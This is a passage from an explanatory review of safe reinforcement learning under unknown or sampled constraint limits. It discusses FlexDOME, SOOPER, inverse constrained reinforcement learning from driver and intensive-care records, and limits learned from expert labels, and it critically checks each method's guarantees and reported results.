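The margin does not drop below 100 points until about 33 patients have received the same dose. A trial that divides its patients evenly among the six doses would need about 250 patients to reach that point, partly because the logarithm grows with the size of the trial. Narrowing the margin to five points at a single dose would require nearly 24,000 patients at that dose.

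The formula gives a wider margin than necessary because it covers all six doses after every patient and uses conservative constants. Zuo and He also give a tighter bound for a single estimate at a single time. With 30 readings, its margin is 25 percentage points, so if the estimate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. That range includes every target toxicity rate in common use.

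### FlexDOME's shrinking safety margin

Zuo and colleagues published a second algorithm for sampled limits, FlexDOME, in 2026. Its theorems cover the strong form of violation. FlexDOME requires the limit to stay constant over time and be the same for every state and action, so it doesn't cover the changing limits that motivated SPOT. Because the limit is the same everywhere, FlexDOME can pool all its readings. In the imaginary dose trial, the margin of error after 30 patients would be about 34 points, however the investigators divided the patients among the doses.

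FlexDOME uses the plain average of the readings as its limit and adds a separate safety margin:

estimated harm ≤ estimated limit − safety margin

The safety margin shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number, so halving the margin takes about 64 times as many episodes.

Even with a safety margin, the Lagrangian update can make the policy swing between overly careful and dangerous. FlexDOME dampens these swings by giving the policy a small bonus for keeping its choices random, so it can't switch abruptly from never overtaking to always overtaking. It also dampens them by shrinking the weight on harm slightly at each update. Both effects fade over time.

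Earlier proofs for the weak form of violation needed the safety margins to cover the errors only in total. Under the strong form, the margin in each episode has to cover that episode's own error. Zuo and colleagues divide the error into four parts and work out how fast each one shrinks, leaving logarithms aside:

| Source of error | Shrinks at least as fast as |
|---|---|
| The untrained starting policy | t^(−1/2) |
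| Updates to the policy and the weight | t^(−1/3) |
| Estimates based on limited data | t^(−1/6) |
| The two damping terms | t^(−1/6) |

The margin shrinks no faster than the slowest-shrinking of these errors. With large enough constants, it eventually exceeds their sum, and from then on the policy stays within the limit. The total strong violation therefore grows at most with logarithms of the number of episodes.

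A policy that keeps a margin loses reward because it can't use the whole limit. Regret grows as the number of episodes to the power 5/6. The next table compares the growth rates for 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Limit | Strong regret | Strong violation | Does the guarantee cover the final policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi and colleagues | Known | 100 | 100 | No, only an average of policies |
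| Müller and colleagues | Known | 5,200 | 5,200 | Yes |
| Zuo and colleagues (FlexDOME) | Sampled | 2,200 | Nearly constant | Yes |

Reducing FlexDOME's average regret per episode to a tenth takes a million times as many episodes, compared with a hundred times as many for a method whose total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

A nearly constant bound on violations can also be very large. The proof allows for the worst possible violation in every episode of a start-up phase, which lasts until the safety margin is at most half the distance between some safe policy's harm and the limit. The length of this phase doesn't depend on how long the system learns, so it counts as a constant even if it is enormous. Zuo and colleagues test FlexDOME on a small problem with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. Their formula gives an initial safety margin there of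 about 26,000 units of harm, although an episode can contain no more than five. The start-up phase would last about 10²⁷ episodes, even with the most favourable assumption about the distance to the limit.

A further theorem states that after enough episodes, the policy in use has exactly zero expected violation. The proof assumes that the learner already knows how actions change the state, so it does not account for errors in learning this from experience.

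### FlexDOME in simulation

In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001, which reduced it to about 0.26 units at the start and 0.05 at the end. They also cut the bonus for rarely tried actions to a thousandth of its theoretical size. The theorems don't cover such a small margin, so the experiments test the idea behind FlexDOME more than its guarantee.

The test problems are abstract, with randomly generated states, rewards and transitions. Each action earns either a reward or a safety point, never both, so reward and safety always conflict. The limit is a minimum of half the safety points expected from the safest policy. In one version, the learner is given this limit. In another, it receives a new reading of the limit in each episode, with a standard deviation of half the limit's true value. Each algorithm ran for 80,000 episodes with five random seeds.

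With sampled limits, FlexDOME was the only one of three algorithms whose violation stayed close to zero. The other two, a standard Lagrangian method and Kitamura and colleagues' UOpt-RPGPD, which also dampens oscillation, kept swinging above and below the limit, and their violations added up. With a known limit, FlexDOME was still the safest but lost slightly more reward than UOpt-RPGPD. When Zuo and colleagues removed the damping terms, the swings returned.

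FlexDOME also performed almost as well as a version that knew the true limit. However, the typical error in the average is only about 0.2% of the threshold after 80,000 readings, whereas it would be about 9% after 30. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a system that has to act safely after a few dozen episodes.

Zuo and colleagues chose the safety margin by trying several values and comparing the violations and regret. This is easy in simulation, but tuning the margin on patients or public roads would cause the violations it is supposed to prevent. Tuning in a simulator first would help only if the simulator resembled the real problem closely enough for the same margin to work.

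### Learning from a safe starting policy

Other recent work assumes that the limit is known and aims to stay within it from the first episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER, an algorithm for settings where the exact effect of actions on the state isn't yet known. It requires a cautious policy that is already safe, which might come from a simulator or offline data. SOOPER is designed to improve on this policy without exceeding the limit.

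Before each action, SOOPER cautiously predicts the harm that would follow if the system took the proposed action and then used the safe policy for the rest of the episode. It adds this prediction to the harm so far in the episode. If the sum is below the limit, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the safe policy takes over.

Suppose the limit is 10 units, and a car has accumulated 4 when its plan is to overtake. Overtaking and then driving cautiously is predicted to add 5 units, for a total of 9, so the car may overtake. Later, the car has accumulated 7 units and the plan is to overtake again. This is now predicted to add 4 units, for a total of 11, so the safe policy takes over. It can still keep the expected total within the limit, because the earlier check allowed the previous action only after confirming that cautious driving afterwards would do so.

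SOOPER makes the prediction cautious by adding a penalty wherever its model of the car's movement is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the safe policy takes over less often. The learned policy trains in simulated episodes that end when the safe policy would take over. It then receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from that point. Training therefore favors avoiding the takeover whenever the learned policy can earn more by itself.

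*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that generates many possible models of how the system moves and accepts a policy only if it stays within a tightened limit in all of them. The guarantee depends on at least one of these models being close to the truth. If each has a 1% chance of being close, 299 models are enough to include a close one with 95% probability, but if the chance is one in a million, it takes about three million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can require many models, and report that far fewer were enough in practice.

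The algorithm also uses a constraint to ensure exploration, requiring each policy to visit situations where the models are uncertain enough for new data to be useful. If the highest-reward policy already does this, the algorithm adds no further exploration.

If their assumptions hold, both algorithms keep the expected harm within the limit in every episode with high probability. The actual harm in a single episode can still exceed the limit by chance. Both papers report tests in simulation and on physical robots. Neither algorithm would help a car that doesn't know the local limit, because both compare every prediction with a value of d that someone has supplied.

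### Why harmless learning needs a safe start

No algorithm can guarantee safety from the first step if it has no information about which actions are safe. Suppose one of two untested drugs causes severe side effects in 10% of patients and the other in 60%, nobody knows which is which, and the limit is 30%. An algorithm could always start with the same drug or choose at random, with any probabilities. The first patient's risk of severe side effects depends on which drug is the more toxic one, and the risks in the two possible cases always add up to 70%. At least one of them is therefore 35% or more, so no algorithm can guarantee meeting the limit in both cases.

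A third drug known to cause side effects in only 5% of patients would solve the problem for the first patient, but giving it to everyone would never show which of the other two is safe. Similarly, keeping a car parked is safe but provides no data about braking on ice. Safe learning therefore also needs a way to infer the risk of untested actions from the safe one. In dose trials, this inference relies on the assumption that toxicity rises with the dose, but not too steeply. Vignola and colleagues assume a prior model of the system whose errors have a known bound, and at least one policy that stays below the limit under every model within that bound.

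If this prior knowledge is wrong, as it was about the starting dose in the TGN1412 trial, the guarantee no longer holds. A wider safety margin at the start reduces this risk, but someone has to choose it before there is any human data.

SPOT and FlexDOME assume only that a safe policy exists and don't need to be given one. Both begin by choosing each action with equal probability. In a trial with six doses, the first patient would be as likely to receive the highest dose as the lowest.

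Developers could combine the two approaches. If a starting policy is known to be safe, the limit must be at least as high as the harm that policy causes. A system could use that policy while it collects readings of the limit, and take more risk only as its strict estimate of the limit rises. This would work in FlexDOME's setting, where a reading is equally informative whatever the system does. In SPOT's setting, however, each action has its own readings, so a system that used only its safe policy would learn nothing about the limits for the actions it avoided.

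## Inferring limits from how drivers and clinicians behave

Zuo and He's algorithm needs measurements of the limit itself, which are often unavailable. But the behaviour of people who already keep within a limit is evidence of it. If a driver stays at 40 km/h on an empty road when going faster would save time, something may be stopping her, such as a speed limit. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses the reward and experts' recorded actions to look for a constraint that explains why the experts passed up some of the reward.

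Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate routes that would have met the expert's objective better than the one taken. They treat these routes as unsafe, because otherwise the expert would have chosen one. This reasoning can reveal a constraint only if the constraint ruled out a route the expert would have preferred. For example, the records of lorry drivers who had no reason to cross a bridge would not reveal its weight limit.

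### From passed-up reward to a limit

Most later methods assume that experts usually, but not always, choose what earns them more. In the version that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the probability of a course of action is:

probability = φ × e^reward ÷ Z

Here, φ runs from zero (forbidden) to one (allowed), and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm has to find φ, and 1 − φ then serves as the harm signal.

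Suppose that a road rewards drivers with one point for every 10 km/h, so 60 km/h earns six points. Of ten drivers, seven travel at 40 km/h and three at 30. The table shows how often a policy would choose each speed under different constraints:

| Speed | No constraint | 60 forbidden | 50 and 60 forbidden | Drivers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1% | 3% | 9% | 0 |
| 30 km/h | 3% | 9% | 24% | 3 |
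| 40 km/h | 9% | 24% | 67% | 7 |
| 50 km/h | 23% | 64% | – | 0 |
| 60 km/h | 64% | – | – | 0 |

In simplified form, the algorithm finds the constraint as follows:

1. It allows every speed and trains a policy, which mostly drives at 60 km/h.
2. It compares the policy with the drivers. The largest excess is at 60 km/h, so it forbids that speed.
3. It trains a new policy under this constraint, which mostly drives at 50 km/h.
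4. No driver does that either, so the algorithm forbids 50 km/h as well.
5. The next policy drives at 40 km/h two thirds of the time and otherwise more slowly. This is close to what the drivers do, so the algorithm stops.

Real algorithms lower φ gradually and for many actions at once.

Forbidding 60 km/h makes the ten drivers' behaviour about 25,000 times more probable under the formula. But nobody drove at 20 km/h, so forbidding that speed in the last step would also raise the probability, by a factor of 2.6. An algorithm that only maximised the probability would therefore forbid slow driving. To avoid this, methods penalise excessive prohibitions and look for the smallest set that explains the data. Even then, limits of 40 km/h and 45 km/h fit these drivers equally well.

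### Highway traffic with a known answer

Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers follow, so researchers can't check an inferred limit against them. Liu and colleagues therefore set their own limits, a top speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) and a minimum gap of 20 metres. For each limit, they trained an agent that was given the limit, kept only the trips on which it complied, and tested whether four algorithms could learn to comply from those trips. The surrounding traffic came from 3,041 scenes in highD, the German motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues also used.

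The table shows how often policies trained on the inferred constraints broke the true limit:

| How the method represents the constraint | Trips over the speed limit | Trips below the minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| As a penalty in the reward | 14% | 19% |
| As a classifier that separates expert trips from others | 33% | 33% |
| As a single best estimate of φ | 31% | 41% |
| As a range of plausible values of φ | 24% | 31% |

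The penalty method had the fewest violations but often drove off the road and earned much less reward. The other three methods broke the limit on 24% to 41% of trips, although they had learned only from trips that stayed within it.

The highway task, also described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), became a common test. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports much better results on it than earlier methods. But even an agent trained with the true limits couldn't avoid every violation, because other cars behave unpredictably, so poor inference doesn't explain all of the violations. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports fewer violations and more reward than competing methods, with its confidence level set at 70%.

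The limits in this test are much looser than a safety engineer would choose. Liu and colleagues rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s because the recorded cars were often already going faster than that when the agent took over. They rejected gaps of 40 and 60 metres because the agent kept leaving the road to maintain them. At 30 m/s, roughly the average speed in the recordings, the common two-second rule requires a gap of 60 metres, three times the gap in the test.

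A policy can also behave correctly under a wrong constraint. In simple grid maps, where researchers can see which squares an algorithm has forbidden, most methods produced policies much like the expert's but usually forbade more squares than the true constraint did. The error would matter if the policy had to cross one of the wrongly forbidden squares to reach a new destination.

### A safe set from drivers with different aims

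The methods in this test need the reward as an input, but real drivers have different destinations and tastes that nobody records. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. Its method, CoCoRL, describes each driver by average totals per trip, such as seconds spent too close to other cars. It accepts any behaviour whose totals are a weighted average of those demonstrated.

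Suppose three drivers are all safe. Per trip, the first averages 8 seconds too close to other cars and none above the speed limit, the second averages 8 seconds above the limit and none too close, and the third does neither. A policy that averages 4 seconds of each is then also safe, because it matches an equal mix of the first two drivers, and any mixture of policies that meet a limit on expected harm also meets it. CoCoRL accepts only policies that match some mixture of the demonstrated drivers, so it rejects one with 8 seconds of each, even though that policy might be safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any behaviour outside the set, some constraint would fit all the demonstrations and still forbid it.

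Adding the same penalty to every driver's reward can't always replace a constraint. If the limit allows 10 seconds of close following per trip, a penalty small enough to let a patient driver use those 10 seconds may be too small to keep a driver in a hurry from exceeding them.

The researchers tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way junction, using computer-generated drivers that shared the same limits, with five random seeds. About 200 demonstrations were enough to produce policies with high rewards. In one test, the method learned from drivers turning left and right, and the policy then had to go straight on. In another, it learned among defensive drivers, and the policy then had to drive among aggressive ones. Every policy it found inside the safe set met the true limits. When the set was small, it sometimes found no policy, and the car stood still before the junction. Policies that learned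 a reward from the same demonstrations usually avoided crashes, but ignored speed limits and safe gaps when these conflicted with the reward.

The guarantee requires every driver to be safe, though not skilful or efficient. If even one driver averages 20 seconds of tailgating, the method treats that average as safe, and tailgating was common in the German recordings. The method also needs accurate averages for each driver. With three features, two limits, 200 drivers, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5% chance of error, Lindner and colleagues' formula requires about 1,350 trips per driver to keep any excess over a limit below one unit.

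### Constraints from intensive-care records

Most inference algorithms test each new policy by letting it act, which is impossible with patients. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) used only records, from 14,313 sepsis patients for training and 6,275 for validation. The paper aimed to correct earlier learned policies that recommended more than 0.75 µg of vasopressor per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for doctors. Those policies also changed the dose by more than 0.75 µg between two time steps in 21% of cases, compared with doctors' 2.5%.

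Their method works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict the doctors' next doses and the patient's next condition. Its inputs are the patient's history and a target for the total reward, which rises as organ function improves.
2. The researchers set an unrealistically high target and let the network generate treatments. They count the results as violations, because a policy that chases more reward than doctors obtained may break the doctors' constraints to get it.
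3. Another network learns a harm signal that is low for the doctors' treatments and high for the generated ones. It considers the patient's history as well as the current state.
4. A constrained learning algorithm uses this signal to train a dosing policy.

The method infers the harm signal but not the limit on its total. Fang and colleagues set this limit to 10 themselves for two of the algorithms they tried in the last step.

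With the inferred signal, the best-performing policy never recommended more than 0.11 µg of vasopressor, which is near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 µg range that Fang and colleagues describe as typical. They consider this appropriate and not too cautious, but a patient in severe shock would probably receive too little. The low doses may be due more to the training than to the inferred signal, because a hand-written constraint that penalised only vasopressor doses above 1 µg and very large amounts of fluid led to a policy that gave almost no vasopressor.

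The paper also reports a typical difference (root mean square) of 1.13 µg between the policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors', which is too large if all the recommended doses were between 0 and 0.11. A policy that never gives the drug differs from the doctors' doses by 0.32, so doses in that range could differ by at most 0.43, assuming the same patients and units.

To relate the policy to survival, Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who had lived and died, then selected the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's. Survivors made up 60.0% of this half, where 50% would mean no relation. The same learning algorithm without the constraint scored 58.9%, so the inferred constraint added about one percentage point, which is within the variation between repetitions. The paper's main reported improvement, 8.85 points over the earlier policy, comes mostly from the change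 of algorithm. As with the AI Clinician, patients whose doses matched the policy's may have been less ill to begin with.

The policy ranked first among ten by one offline estimate of its value and last by another, behind a policy that chose doses at random.

The inferred harm was higher for patients who died, and it rose with organ failure and with lactate, a blood marker of severe sepsis. Fang and colleagues conclude that the inferred harm reflects the quality of medical decisions. But the sickest patients do badly on all three measures however well their doctors treat them, so it may partly reflect how ill the patients were.

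Intensive-care doctors could help tell the two apart by reviewing treatments that the signal marks as harmful. Fang and colleagues compared their results with recorded doses and deaths, but do not report asking doctors to assess the inferred constraints. They acknowledge that their method assumes the recorded decisions were optimal, which is not always realistic.

### Filling in the numbers of a known rule

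Sometimes engineers know the form of a rule and lack only a number, as in "always keep at least x metres from the car ahead". Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, write such rules in signal temporal logic with blanks for the numbers. An expert fills the blanks indirectly, by labelling whole runs as safe or unsafe:

1. The software starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs. It looks for numbers that minimise the average of two error rates, the share of safe runs the rule rejects and the share of unsafe runs it accepts.
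2. A Lagrangian method trains a policy under this rule, with a limit of zero violations.
3. The policy produces 50 new runs, and the expert labels them.
4. The software adds these labels to the old ones and repeats the process until at least 90% of the new runs are safe, or 75% in the hardest task.

Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three simulated tasks in Safety Gymnasium. The average number of rounds, which determines the number of labels, was 9, 17 and 6 for the three tasks.

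| Task | Numbers to learn | Labels | Violations per episode without a rule | With the learned rule | With the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two boundaries | 2 | 470 | 390.3 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Reaching a goal among eight hazards | 16 | 870 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
| Running below a speed limit | 1 | 320 | 957.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

When the method had to learn 16 numbers, it removed only half of the violations. A program that knew the true rule labelled the runs without mistakes, whereas a person judging hundreds of runs would probably make some.

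In the running task, the software learned a speed limit of 3.35 when the true one was 3.21. The learned limit still classified every evaluation run correctly, presumably because no run had a top speed between the two values. Labels can only narrow the limit to the gap between the fastest safe run and the slowest unsafe one. Closing that gap requires runs near the limit, and some of them will exceed it. That is acceptable in a simulator, but in medicine experts would have to label treatment plans on paper, because giving patients the treatments just to label them would amount to a clinical trial.

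Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee a safe policy. In an earlier paper, *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they also let the software search for the form of the rule, but tested this only in grid worlds.

### What else could explain the behaviour

The ten drivers who stay at 40 km/h may prefer that speed because it saves fuel. If the reward were highest at 40 km/h, it would explain their behaviour without a constraint. Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that algorithms avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known. Which explanation is right makes little difference on this road, but it matters on the next street, because a driver who was saving fuel has left no evidence about the speed limit there.

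Comparing people with different aims makes it easier to infer the limits they share. If a commuter, a courier and a tourist all stay at 40 km/h, a shared limit is a more likely explanation than a shared preference for that speed. CoCoRL has this advantage because it learns from drivers with several reward functions. But it can't distinguish a speed limit from potholes, which would also slow down all three drivers.

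Doctors may not use a treatment because of a shortage. If a hospital has no specialist at night to carry out a procedure, its records will show that doctors never use it between midnight and six, and an algorithm could infer that the procedure is dangerous at night. Clinicians' habits can also mislead an algorithm. If it assumed their decisions were optimal, it would learn to leave very low blood pressure largely untreated, as the clinicians in Festor and colleagues' study often did. The true reason for a decision may also be missing from the records, as it was for the patients with unrecorded swelling.

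Errors that most experts share are the hardest to detect. Doctors long avoided giving beta-blockers, which slow the heart, to patients with heart failure because they expected the drugs to make the condition worse. Large trials in the 1990s showed that beta-blockers reduce deaths in many of these patients. An algorithm trained on records from the 1980s would have inferred a constraint against the drugs, and more records from that decade would only have strengthened that inference.

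Expert labels can correct for a shortage or a habit, because a doctor can mark a treatment as safe even if nobody at the hospital uses it. They don't correct errors that most doctors share, and in the 1980s most doctors would have labelled beta-blockers unsafe for these patients. A conservative safe set includes only what experts have done, so it doesn't depend on knowing why they did it. If what they did was safe, misunderstanding their reasons may deny patients a benefit but doesn't expose them to a new danger. A policy restricted in this way would never have tried beta-blockers.

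Experts who break the rules cause the opposite problem, an inferred limit that is too lax. In the strictest version of the formula, where φ is either zero or one, a single driver at 50 km/h rules out a limit of 40, because the model would give that trip zero probability. Liu and colleagues studied this with simulated robots by adding random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. The resulting policies broke the true limit more often as this share grew. Speeding, which was also common in the German recordings, may be harder to correct for than random mistakes because the errors are all in the same direction.

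Where the law sets a limit, engineers can use it as a ceiling and accept an inferred limit only if it is stricter. A car could still learn customs that no traffic code spells out, such as the larger gaps that drivers tend to leave behind lorries, according to Liu and colleagues. Intensive-care dosing has fewer such ceilings. Fang and colleagues note that vasopressors have no single lethal dose, because patients differ in how much they can tolerate.
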